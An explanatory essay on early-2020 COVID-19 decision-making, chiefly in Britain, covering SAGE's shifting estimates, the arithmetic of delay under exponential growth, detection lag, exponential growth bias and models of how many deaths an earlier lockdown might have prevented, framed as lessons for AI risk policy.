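# Lessons from early pandemic policy for acting on fast-moving AI risks

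## What governments knew and did in early 2020

In late 2019 a coronavirus new to humans began to spread in Wuhan, China. The disease it causes, COVID-19, reached most of the world within three months, and by the end of March 2020 many governments had ordered people to stay at home. Officials made those decisions before they knew how deadly the disease was, how many people had it or whether there would ever be a vaccine. Closing schools and workplaces was certain to do harm, and the threat might turn out smaller than they feared. Waiting would bring better evidence, but infections would keep rising in the meantime.

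People who debate policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this period because they face a similar problem. AI systems are improving quickly, experts disagree about how dangerous they may become, and some harms may be large before anyone can measure them. Supporters of early regulation point to the weeks that governments lost in February and March 2020, while opponents point to the damage lockdowns did and to emergency rules that lasted longer than people expected.

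### Basic terms

An epidemic in its early phase tends to grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. With a doubling time of five days, 1,000 infections become 2,000 after five days and 4,000 after ten. The reproduction number, or R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R does not measure how quickly those infections happen, so for the same R, the doubling time is much shorter if people pass the virus on within a few days of catching it than if they take weeks.

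Advisory restrictions are non-binding official requests to isolate or keep apart from other people. A lockdown is a legally binding order to stay at home except for listed purposes, such as buying food.

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on the model that produces them. A die roll is uncertain in the ordinary sense, since everyone agrees on the odds. In January 2020 nobody could give agreed odds for a British epidemic. The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full evidence is no reason to delay acting against a serious threat. Governments adopted a well-known version of it for environmental damage in the Rio Declaration of 1992. People who accept the rule can still disagree about how serious a threat has to be and which action to take.

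### January and February 2020

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) picked up a statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". According to WHO's timeline (2020), Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus by 9 January, and WHO had its genetic sequence two days later. It was still unclear whether the virus passed from person to person. British government advisers' minutes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), show that in mid-January they had reports of 41 confirmed cases and no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission. On 14 January WHO told journalists that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible", but tweeted the same day that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of any. A week later its regional office considered it very clear that there was at least some human-to-human transmission.

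The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gathers experts from government, universities and industry during a civil emergency, held its first meeting on the virus on 22 January. Heather Hallett, who chairs the British inquiry, describes SAGE's product in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) as a consensus view on scientific matters, which ministers use to make policy. According to the *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020), the experts judged it highly probable that R was above 1, and almost certain that China had many more cases than it had reported. They thought the death rate was lower than that of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, but said it was too early to give a figure. They had no evidence yet on whether people were infectious before they showed symptoms. The data were too poor to construct a reliable worst case, and the experts could not say whether they would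 need to meet again.

SAGE met again six days later with firmer numbers. The *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020) put R between 2 and 3 and the doubling time at three to four days, and noted early signs that people without symptoms were infecting others. For planning, SAGE chose a worst case similar to an influenza pandemic with no vaccine or specific treatment.

WHO's emergency committee could advise only that the outbreak was an international emergency or that it was not, with no intermediate level of warning. On 23 January its members split evenly, several of them because they thought they had too little information for a binary choice. WHO declared an emergency on the committee's advice on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases and no deaths. On 4 February, with 176 cases outside China, WHO's director-general told member states that they had "a window of opportunity".

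Britain made little use of February 2020, which Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls "a lost month". The report says the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in the reasonable worst case. Hallett judged the month knowing what happened in March, but the minutes of 28 January partly support her. Advisers already had a frightening estimate of how fast the virus spread, though they lacked a reliable death rate and did not know how many infections were going unnoticed.

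### March 2020 in the United Kingdom

The *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), issued by SAGE's modelling subgroup on 2 March, described sustained transmission within the UK as likely. Three days later SAGE had direct signs of it, because intensive care units had found patients who had neither travelled nor met anyone who had. SAGE still saw "no scientific grounds to move away from containment", which meant tracing and isolating individual cases (*SAGE 13 minutes*, 2020). It advised ministers to plan for household isolation within one to two weeks.

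By 10 March SAGE thought that the UK had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 cases in all. The *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020) place the country four to five weeks behind Italy and, without further measures, 10 to 14 weeks from the peak. SAGE proposed that people with symptoms start isolating when total intensive care cases reached about 100, which it expected within ten days. Whole households would start isolating one to three weeks later.

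On 12 March, the day after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, Boris Johnson announced in the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that Britain was moving from containing the disease to delaying its spread. He asked anyone with a fever or a new cough to stay at home for seven days and warned that the true number of cases was "perhaps much higher" than tests had confirmed. On 13 March SAGE found that its picture of the epidemic was out of date because data took five to seven days to reach the modellers. There were more cases than they had expected, and the country was probably further along the epidemic curve. According to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), community testing ended the same day so that laboratories could return results faster for hospitals and health workers. As a result, the official count would miss most people who were ill at home.

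On Monday 16 March, SAGE changed its advice and called for more social distancing as soon as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that there were 5,000 to 10,000 new cases per day, according to the minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020). Six days earlier, it had given the same range for total cases in the country. SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days, and it called the ratio of asymptomatic to symptomatic infections the "central unknown". The BBC's *Lack of urgency in government as Covid spread, inquiry told* reports that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published research the same day suggesting that 250,000 people could die without more drastic action.

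That afternoon the government introduced advisory restrictions. Johnson (2020), in *PM statement on coronavirus*, asked whole households to isolate for 14 days if one member had symptoms, and asked everyone else to stop non-essential contact, work from home where possible and avoid pubs and theatres. The request for household isolation came four days after the request to individuals, rather than one to three weeks after.

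On 18 March, SAGE could not tell whether the new measures would be enough, and it concluded that it would not find out in time. Reliable data on their effect would take two to three weeks to arrive, and by then hospitals were likely to be under heavy pressure. SAGE advised closing schools nationally and said that if further measures were necessary, it would be better to take them early (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). By the previous day, the country had confirmed 1,950 cases in total, fewer than the number of new cases SAGE believed were occurring each day.

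In a paper to the prime minister dated 18 March 2020, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, calculated that London's intensive care beds would be full in about 15 days. London had 800 of these beds, and COVID-19 patients or others already occupied more than 100 of them. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, at five to six days each. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published extracts from the paper.

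The answer depended on the doubling time, on which experts disagreed. On 20 March the modelling subgroup SPI-M-O estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days and that London would very likely run out of capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began at once. A group at the University of Manchester estimated that the whole epidemic was doubling in less than three days and that the health service would be overwhelmed in ten days; House and Hall noted in *UK predictions for SAGE* that the effect of existing measures was not yet visible. A doubling time of three days would reduce Whitty's 15 days to nine.

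By 23 March SAGE had raised its estimate of R to between 2.6 and 2.8, and it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. The *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) show that officials still had to work out the true infection rate in the community and were due to report the following week. That evening Johnson gave the country "a very simple instruction" that people must stay at home (*Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, 2020). Police would be able to fine people and break up gatherings, and shops selling non-essential goods would close at once, according to the text in Highland Council's *UK Prime Minister Addresses the Nation*. Regulations gave the order legal force in England three days later.

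Other governments chose differently on much the same evidence. New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March, before its first recorded death. Australia had 1,765 cases and seven deaths by 22 March and began its first national lockdown a week later. Nobody yet knew whether a vaccine or treatment would come, and Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry describes its governments' approach as "precautionary". Sweden relied mostly on advice and never ordered its population to stay at home.

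### The national inquiries and their limits

A national inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up after a major event. People from outside the government lead it, gather documents and testimony, and recommend changes. It does not decide guilt or award damages. All four of these countries have held one on the pandemic.

The British inquiry began work in 2022 under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets its chair compel witnesses and documents. It covers the whole UK and divides its work into ten topics, or modules, most with their own public hearings. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. The second, on political decisions, followed in November 2025, and others are due until 2027.

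Sweden's government appointed its Corona Commission in June 2020, while the epidemic was still under way. The commission used documents, interviews and commissioned research to examine how the government, national agencies, regions and municipalities had responded. It delivered its final report in February 2022.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an independent inquiry in September 2023, and its three-member panel reported in October 2024. The panel relied on evidence that people gave voluntarily. It received 2,201 public submissions, held 27 roundtables with more than 300 people, and spoke to the former prime minister and state leaders.

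New Zealand set up a royal commission in December 2022 to draw lessons for future pandemics. It gathered evidence largely through private meetings and written submissions, and reported in November 2024. By then, a new government had ordered a second phase, with different commissioners, to examine more closely the decisions on vaccines and lockdowns in 2021 and 2022.

These reports are the fullest existing accounts of who knew what, but hindsight affects them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that by 13 March 2020 the true number of cases was clearly "several times higher" than earlier estimates. SAGE's wording that day was milder. It believed that there were "more cases" than it had expected, and that the epidemic remained on broadly the same trajectory with the same time to peak. The higher estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day first appeared in its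 minutes on 16 March. The three-day difference matters because it was more than half the epidemic's doubling time, by SAGE's own estimate.

Witnesses' memories shift in the same direction. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chair of SAGE, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the advice had changed in mid-March because the doubling time had turned out to be three days. The blog julesandjames (2023) compares his testimony with SAGE's minutes, which give a doubling time of five to six days on 16 March and five to seven on 18 March. They give three to four days only on 23 March, for intensive care patients. Some modellers may well have suspected the shorter figure earlier. The minutes are still better evidence of what SAGE told ministers at the time than Vallance's testimony is, although they record only a consensus and leave out most of the argument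 behind it.

Governments also decide what an inquiry may examine. Johnson set the terms of reference for the inquiry that judged his decisions. The Australian panel concentrated on the federal government, although the states imposed most of the country's lockdowns. In New Zealand, a new government changed the questions the inquiry was asked to examine.

The inquiries also measure success differently. Hallett asks whether decisions were reasonable given the information available, and whether Britain could have reduced its deaths and the social and economic damage. Part of her answer rests on a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson reject this estimate as speculation. The Australian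 panel compares its country with others and concludes that Australia fared well, despite having no plan for closing the borders or enforcing quarantine. Sweden's commission gives weight to personal freedom. It considers the choice of advice over compulsion broadly right, but finds that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in February and March 2020.

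## How a short delay becomes costly when a threat doubles

Hallett's estimate that a week's delay led to about 23,000 deaths depends heavily on how fast infections were doubling in March 2020. Waiting a week does limited harm when an epidemic is growing slowly, but infections can increase severalfold in that time when it is growing fast. A government may not know how fast its epidemic is growing until the week has passed.

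### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose N people have caught the virus by the first day a government could act, and this total doubles every T days. It reaches 2N after T days, 4N after 2T days and 8N after 3T days. During a delay of d days, the total doubles d/T times, so the delay multiplies it by 2^(d/T).

If a threat doubles every three days, it doubles 7/3, or about 2.33, times during a seven-day delay, so it grows by a factor of 2^2.33, or about 5.0. The table gives the factor for other cases.

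| Doubling time | 3-day delay | 7-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.0 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| 5 days | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 7 days | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the measure works equally well whenever it starts, the epidemic takes the same course from a higher starting point, and later cases, admissions and deaths all rise by the same factor. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* (Steinegger, Granell and colleagues, 2023) derives this result for Spain's first wave, where delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles the deaths. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of the German epidemic in which shifting strict distancing by five days changed total cases more than threefold. The growth rate in that paper implies a doubling time of about 2.5 days, so the formula gives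 a factor of four for a five-day shift.

The formula also shows how long a health service has before it runs out of beds. The time left is T × log2(capacity ÷ current patients), which is how Whitty got 15 days from an eightfold margin in London. Doubling the number of beds adds only one doubling time.

Officials who believe infections double every five days expect a week's wait to multiply the epidemic by 2.6. If the true doubling time is three days, the epidemic grows by a factor of 5.0, nearly twice what they expected. After d days, the ratio of the true total to the expected one is 2^(d/3 − d/5), or 2^(d/7.5), so it doubles every seven and a half days. After two weeks, the officials expect a sevenfold rise and get a 25-fold one.

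### How Britain got the doubling time wrong

SAGE was close to this position in mid-March. It had put the doubling time at three to four days in its minutes of 28 January, but at five to six days in those of 16 March. By 20 March, a team led from the University of Manchester, which included House and Hall, had estimated a much shorter time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) published the full analysis in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*. They fitted exponential curves to confirmed cases in European countries before restrictions took hold, and found that cases doubled every three days on average, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days by country.

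Confirmed cases can seem to grow faster than infections when a country expands its testing. Pellis and colleagues doubted that this effect could last more than a few days or affect so many countries in the same way. They also found that Italian hospital and intensive care figures, which depend less on testing policy, doubled every two to three days.

The longer estimates came mostly from Wuhan, where early studies had found doubling times of six to seven days. They appeared in leading journals, and other researchers kept citing them. *Epidemic interventions*, a paper on simple epidemic models, describes the disagreement in Britain, where the Imperial College model used a doubling time of five days while the Manchester researchers argued for about three.

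Scientists' and journalists' focus on R may have made the error harder to see. One early study estimated R at 2.2, using a doubling time of 7.4 days and a long gap between one infection and the next, taken from SARS. Pellis and colleagues showed that an R of 2.2 is also compatible with a doubling time of about 3.5 days if that gap is shorter.

At the modelling subgroup's meeting on 20 March, government modellers at Public Health England also presented an estimated doubling time of three days, based on English cases and deaths. SAGE then revised its figure. By the Manchester team's own account, the new estimate was key evidence for closing pubs and restaurants that day.

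How far SAGE overestimated the doubling time is still disputed. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days and said his team's report of 16 March had explored values in that range. A study of British critical care admissions, *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, found 2.8 days. A week's delay multiplied the epidemic by 3.2 to 3.7 on Ferguson's figures and by 5.7 on the study's. SAGE's estimate of five to six days implied a factor of only 2.2 to 2.6, so its advice understated the effect of a week's delay whether Ferguson's figures or the study's are right.

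### What officials could see, and when

Detection lag is the time between when a harm starts to spread and when it shows up in the data that decision-makers see. For COVID-19, this lag was long compared with the doubling time.

Someone who catches the virus on day 0 develops symptoms around day 5; the estimates that Pellis and colleagues collected range from 4.8 to 6.4 days. Until then the person has no reason to seek a test, but may already be infecting others. British patients who needed hospital care reached hospital an average of 5.1 days after their first symptoms, or around day 10. In Singapore the same step took 2.6 days. Testing and reporting add further delay, and Dehning and colleagues estimated that German case reports trailed infections by a median of 11.4 days.

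Deaths come later. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Childs, Kain et al., 2021) cites a mean of 17.8 days from first symptoms to death, which puts death around day 23 after infection. Spanish health authorities reported a median of only 11 days, or day 16.

These durations allow a rough estimate of how many infections exist when the first person dies. Steinegger and colleagues calculated that 1.18% of infected people in Spain died, or about one in 85, so on average an outbreak reaches 85 infections before one is fatal. If that patient dies 23 days later and infections double every three days, they double 7.7 more times before the death and reach about 17,000. With a five-day doubling time, they reach about 2,100. With the shorter Spanish interval of 16 days, the totals for the same two doubling times are about 3,400 and 800.

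The figure of 17,000 is probably too high, because it assumes every fatal illness lasts the average time. Some patients die much sooner, and in a fast-growing epidemic they make up a large share of the first deaths. The fatality ratio is uncertain too. Spain officially counted about 28,000 deaths in the first wave, but total deaths were around 50,000 above normal, so the virus may have killed more than one in 85 of the people it infected. Even by the lowest of these estimates, hundreds of people have caught the virus by the time the first one dies.

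The British critical care study shows the same effect at a later stage. It estimated that each patient admitted to critical care represented about 120 infections, although its range extended into the tens of thousands. For 23 March it estimated 114,000 new infections and 258 critical care reports, or about 440 new infections per report. This ratio is higher than 120 because infections kept multiplying while those patients were falling ill. Projecting the study's growth rate backwards gives about 20,000 new infections on 16 March, when SAGE was estimating 5,000 to 10,000 new cases. Both daily infection figures assume steady exponential growth, so the 23 March figure may be too high if people had already cut their contacts.

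Limited testing made the official count both late and low. A country that tests anyone with a cough can find an infection within about a week. After the UK ended community testing on 13 March, it found mainly serious infections, around day 10 or later. Suppose a country finds one infection in ten, nine days late, while infections double every three days. The missed cases make the true total ten times the count, and the three doublings during the lag multiply that by eight, so it is 80 times the count.

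Officials can estimate an epidemic's doubling time from case counts that miss many infections, as long as the counts always miss the same share, because they then grow at the same rate as infections. That share changes when laboratories reach their limit. Confirmed cases can then rise no faster than the number of tests, and the epidemic appears to slow while infections continue to double. For this reason, Childs and colleagues fitted their model of Santa Clara County, California, to deaths rather than confirmed cases. Hospital data have similar problems. Steinegger and colleagues left out Spain's intensive care figures, partly because overloaded hospitals seemed to have changed whom they admitted.

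Detection lag also hides the effect of a government's measures. After the UK asked people with symptoms to isolate, confirmed cases kept doubling about every three days for another nine days, an eightfold rise. The British figures are hard to interpret on their own because community testing ended at the same time, but Pellis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy after schools closed nationwide on 5 March. A government that tries a mild measure and waits to see whether it is enough may therefore face eight times as many cases if it is not. The Manchester team presented this calculation to the modelling subgroup on 23 March and argued that ministers had to decide on further measures before they knew what closing the pubs had achieved. Because of the same lag, infections can start rising again after restrictions end while reported cases are still falling.

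### Where the simple formula breaks

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. At three days per doubling, a single infection would become 67 million, roughly the population of the UK, in 78 days. Growth has to slow well before that, and in March 2020 it slowed mainly because people had less contact with one another.

Some people began travelling less before governments ordered them to. Steinegger and colleagues analysed the movements of about 13 million Spanish mobile phone users and found that travel began to fall on 10 March, five days before the national lockdown. It fell most in the provinces with the most cases. Madrid and the Basque province of Álava also closed their schools on 10 March, so the drop was only partly voluntary.

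Dehning and colleagues inferred growth rates that imply infections in Germany doubled every 2.3 days until about 7 March, every 5.8 days until about 16 March and every 35 days until about 24 March, after which they fell. A week's delay would have multiplied infections by about eight in the first period but by only 1.15 in the third. The slowdowns roughly match the timing of the cancellation of large events, the closure of schools and many shops, and a ban on most contact, but the model cannot separate the effects of these measures from those of what people were already doing on their own.

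Voluntary caution therefore reduces the harm from delaying an order. It cannot fully replace early action, because people respond to reported cases and deaths, which lag behind infections for the public as much as for ministers. It also does not always last. The model by Childs and colleagues predicted deaths in Santa Clara County well in late spring, but did not predict the rise in cases after the county relaxed its stay-at-home order in June.

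Immunity also slows an epidemic, since people who have recovered are less likely to catch the virus again. If everyone is equally exposed and recovery gives full protection, R is proportional to the share of people still susceptible. An R of 3 drops below 1 only after two-thirds of the population has had the virus. About 5% of Spaniards had caught it by the end of April 2020, which would reduce an R of 3 to 2.85. Immunity therefore did little to end the first wave, and leaving it out of the formula was safe for the early weeks.

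Acting later can even be better if a measure can last only a short time. A brief lockdown at the very start leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so the epidemic can return at full speed once the lockdown ends. *Epidemic interventions* explains that earlier modelling had suggested a short intervention might reduce peak hospital demand most if it began somewhat later. This argument does not apply to a government that can keep restrictions going or expects to use the time to build up testing or obtain a vaccine. It also requires officials to know where they are on the epidemic curve, which SAGE did not know in mid-March.

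Taken literally, the formula implies that acting a week earlier prevents 62% of later deaths if infections double every five days, and 80% if they double every three. These percentages are too high if people had already begun to keep their distance, so to estimate the deaths from a real delay, researchers have to fit a model to the actual course of the epidemic.

### Why people underestimate doubling

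Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how quickly a compounding quantity grows. Psychologists had studied it for decades before the pandemic. In an early experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. People applied a constant growth factor that was far too small, typically with an exponent less than a fifth of the true one, according to the summary in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). If a quantity doubles at every step, someone who uses exactly a fifth of the true exponent will expect it to grow by about 15% per step. After ten steps, they will expect it to have quadrupled, when it will actually have grown 1,024-fold.

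Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this much-cited study "seriously flawed", but later experiments with other designs have also found the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reported that people made much smaller errors when they saw the same kind of process as a shrinking series. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment during the pandemic in which 122 people read epidemic curves and predicted how they would continue. They greatly underestimated the growth, especially on graphs with an ordinary scale and when the epidemic was further advanced.

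*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In the first, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants had not simply thought the outbreak was small. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

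In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences warning them that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than the control group's, and they were more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.019, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the warning had no effect).

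In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Cases would double five times in that period, a 32-fold rise. One group first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Its final estimates were 173% higher than those of the group that answered in one step, and it showed more support for distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Knowing the doubling time was evidently not enough for people to grasp how much cases would grow.

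Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 128 German students in November 2020. They expected a weaker bias because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. The researchers told the students that infections had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days and asked them to estimate the total after another 15 days. Continued doubling would bring it to 1.6 million. The researchers told some of the students to double the number every three days and gave them space to note the steps. These students' estimates were 142% higher on average than those of the rest.

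The effect on support was less clear. Students who got the help approved more of limits on contact (p = 0.037), but their views on closing restaurants and requiring masks hardly differed from the control group's, and the difference on part-remote schooling was too small to be reliable. With four measures tested, one positive result at that level could be due to chance. In the replication, Jäckle and Ettensperger also questioned the American data because they suspect that 10 to 15% of the MTurk participants answered carelessly or at random, which raises the average estimate in this task. Both teams measured opinions immediately after the exercise, so neither showed that people later behaved differently.

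Better arithmetic may not be enough to make people see the value of early action. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with 459 students from outside science and engineering. Some of them answered questions about growth and then estimated how many cases a measure would prevent. Mistakes about growth fully explained the answers of only about a quarter of this group. People also tend not to notice their mistakes. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, even though they were paid for accuracy.

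None of these experiments tested ministers or their scientific advisers. The bias may help to explain why politicians and the public found small case numbers reassuring in February 2020, but it does not explain SAGE's error in March. SAGE's modellers knew how to calculate exponential growth, but they started from a doubling time that was too long. Writing out each step helps someone who expects linear growth, but the answer will still be wrong if the doubling time is wrong.

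## What studies of earlier lockdowns found

Researchers estimated the effect of an earlier lockdown by fitting models to what happened and then rerunning them with one decision changed. Most of these studies estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about half to three-quarters of first-wave deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took its figure of 23,000 deaths from this research, but that figure came from modelling a different decision from the one the inquiry described.

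### How researchers rerun an epidemic

Most of these models build on a simple scheme that Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe in *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*. The scheme divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected but not yet infectious, infectious (I) and recovered. The number of new infections each day is β × S × I ÷ N. The transmission rate, β, combines how often people meet and how easily the virus passes between them. While nearly everyone is susceptible, R equals β multiplied by the average number of days people are infectious. If they are infectious for five days on average and β is 0.6, R is 3. If distancing cuts β to 0.15, R falls to 0.75 and the epidemic shrinks.

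Researchers can't observe the transmission rate, β, directly, so they let it vary over time and search for the values that best reproduce recorded deaths, hospital admissions or cases in the model. They then change the timing of a measure and run the model again.

Kamiya, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2023) give an exact rule for this last step in *Estimating time-dependent contact*. They estimated how much contact people in Ireland had in each week of the pandemic's first year. To simulate a lockdown seven days earlier, they kept their estimates up to seven days before the real lockdown, then switched straight to the contact levels from the lockdown itself. This effectively removes the last week before the lockdown. The faster infections were growing in that week, the more hospital admissions its removal prevents. Much of the dispute over these studies is therefore about how fast infections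 were growing just before governments acted.

### Two estimates for England

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger model, with separate age groups, care homes and stages of hospital treatment. The model was fitted to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and surveys of antibodies in blood donors. It put deaths up to 1 July 2020 at 48,600. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced that total to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised it to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). If the model is right, each true value has a 95% chance of lying in the range given.

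Starting the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths (about 10,000 to 33,000). A further week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London, where the epidemic had started about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December (1,100 to 14,100). Per week, starting earlier would have prevented more than five times as many deaths as finishing later.

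In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method to avoid uncertain assumptions about the disease. They took confirmed cases, mostly from hospitals, and looked for when growth changed. Cases grew by about 21% a day until 20 to 23 March and by about 6% a day until 3 to 7 April, then fell by about 4% a day. They attributed the first change to voluntary distancing, which they dated from 17 March, and the second to the lockdown, which they dated from 24 March. They then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both changes happening a week earlier.

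The team estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases up to 1 June by 74%. Assuming that deaths fell in proportion, there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths, including 21,000 fewer in hospitals. Locking down two weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 93% and deaths by about 43,000. These results closely match the simple delay formula. Cases that grow by 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so acting a week earlier divides the total by 3.8, a reduction of 74%.

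An earlier start would also have shortened the lockdown. England had about 636 new confirmed cases a day on 1 June, after 69 days of full lockdown. With measures a week earlier, it would have reached that level after 35 days, because cases fell much more slowly than they had risen. A week's growth in March multiplied cases by 3.8, and at a decline of 4% a day, reversing that takes about 33 days.

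Knock and colleagues and Arnold and colleagues both moved voluntary distancing as well as the lockdown, so this does not explain why the first team found about half as many deaths and the second about a quarter as many. Knock and colleagues wrote only of moving "the lockdown", but Neil Ferguson, a co-author, confirmed that their rerun also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March. His confirmation is reported in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* by Humpherson (2026), who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how British public bodies use statistics.

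Care homes are a more likely explanation. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths everywhere would fall in step with cases. In the Knock model, infections among care home residents kept rising after the lockdown began, with regional peaks ranging from 31 March in London to 20 April in the East of England. Care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by August. Arnold and colleagues thought an earlier lockdown would have helped care homes less, and they trusted their hospital figure more. If an earlier lockdown had saved those 21,000 hospital patients and no one else, total deaths would have fallen by 45%, close to the 47% that Knock and colleagues found. That is an extreme case, since an earlier lockdown would surely have protected some people who died elsewhere.

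Arnold and colleagues estimated about 8,900 to 14,800 remaining deaths, a range entirely below that of Knock and colleagues. Each range covers only the uncertainty within one model, so the real uncertainty is wider than either.

### What the figure of 23,000 measures

The inquiry's executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that first-wave deaths in England would have been 48% lower if ministers had imposed a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March. Humpherson traced the percentage to Ferguson's evidence and the Knock paper, whose rounded totals give 47%. The inquiry calculated the figure of 23,000 fewer deaths itself by subtraction.

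Humpherson objected that the word "established" made the estimate sound much more certain than it was, and that the summary misdescribed the scenario. The inquiry wrote about bringing the lockdown forward to 16 March, but in the model the advisory restrictions also moved forward, to 9 March, so people had already been reducing their contacts for a week when the lockdown began. Humpherson did not question the inquiry's conclusions about when Britain should have locked down.

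The difference is probably large, based on a rough calculation using the growth rates from Arnold and colleagues. If voluntary distancing had begun when it did and only the lockdown had come a week earlier, England would have avoided a week of 6% daily growth rather than a week of 21% daily growth. Total cases would have fallen by roughly 40%, compared with 74% if both measures had come a week earlier. On this reasoning, a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented substantially fewer than 23,000 deaths if the advisory restrictions had not also been moved earlier.

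In a reply also titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths, and that Hallett had used the model to illustrate a finding that rested on all the evidence. He noted that the paper had not made clear how it treated voluntary restrictions, but held that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position". The clarification does not overturn Hallett's view that Britain acted too late, but it does mean that the figure cannot show how many deaths the lockdown alone would have prevented.

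Other critics reject the estimate altogether. According to Johnston, Heneghan and Jefferson call it speculation and object that the inquiry presented it as historical fact. The regulator's complaint about wording supports the second objection. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls a near-halving of deaths "simply not credible", because a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. That average measures the effect of lockdowns across many places and dates, whereas the Knock rerun moved a whole set of measures forward during a period of rapid growth. A lockdown could add little to advisory restrictions even if starting both a week earlier would have prevented many deaths.

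### Evidence from other places and from 1918

Two early British studies gave results close to Arnold's. As Arnold and colleagues report, Dagpunar estimated that intervening a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths by 72%, or about 28,000, and Dropkin estimated 30,000 fewer deaths by 9 June. For the United States, they cite an early version of a study by Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020). It estimated that introducing measures a week earlier would have reduced reported infections by 57% and reported deaths by 54% by 3 May, and that introducing them two weeks earlier would have reduced both by 89%.

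Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Implementation of the Lockdown on the Number of COVID-19 Deaths*, modelled a more drastic change, in which four European countries locked down as early in their epidemics as the Chinese province of Hubei, three days after reaching 50 cases. They estimated that the UK would have locked down on 6 March and had 90% fewer deaths by mid-August, 4,071 instead of 41,361. The estimated reductions were 92% in France, 81% in Italy and 78% in Spain. The team fitted one trend in deaths before the lockdown and another starting 18 days after it. These percentages are probably too high, because this method attributes the whole change in trend to the lockdown, including any part due to milder measures and voluntary caution.

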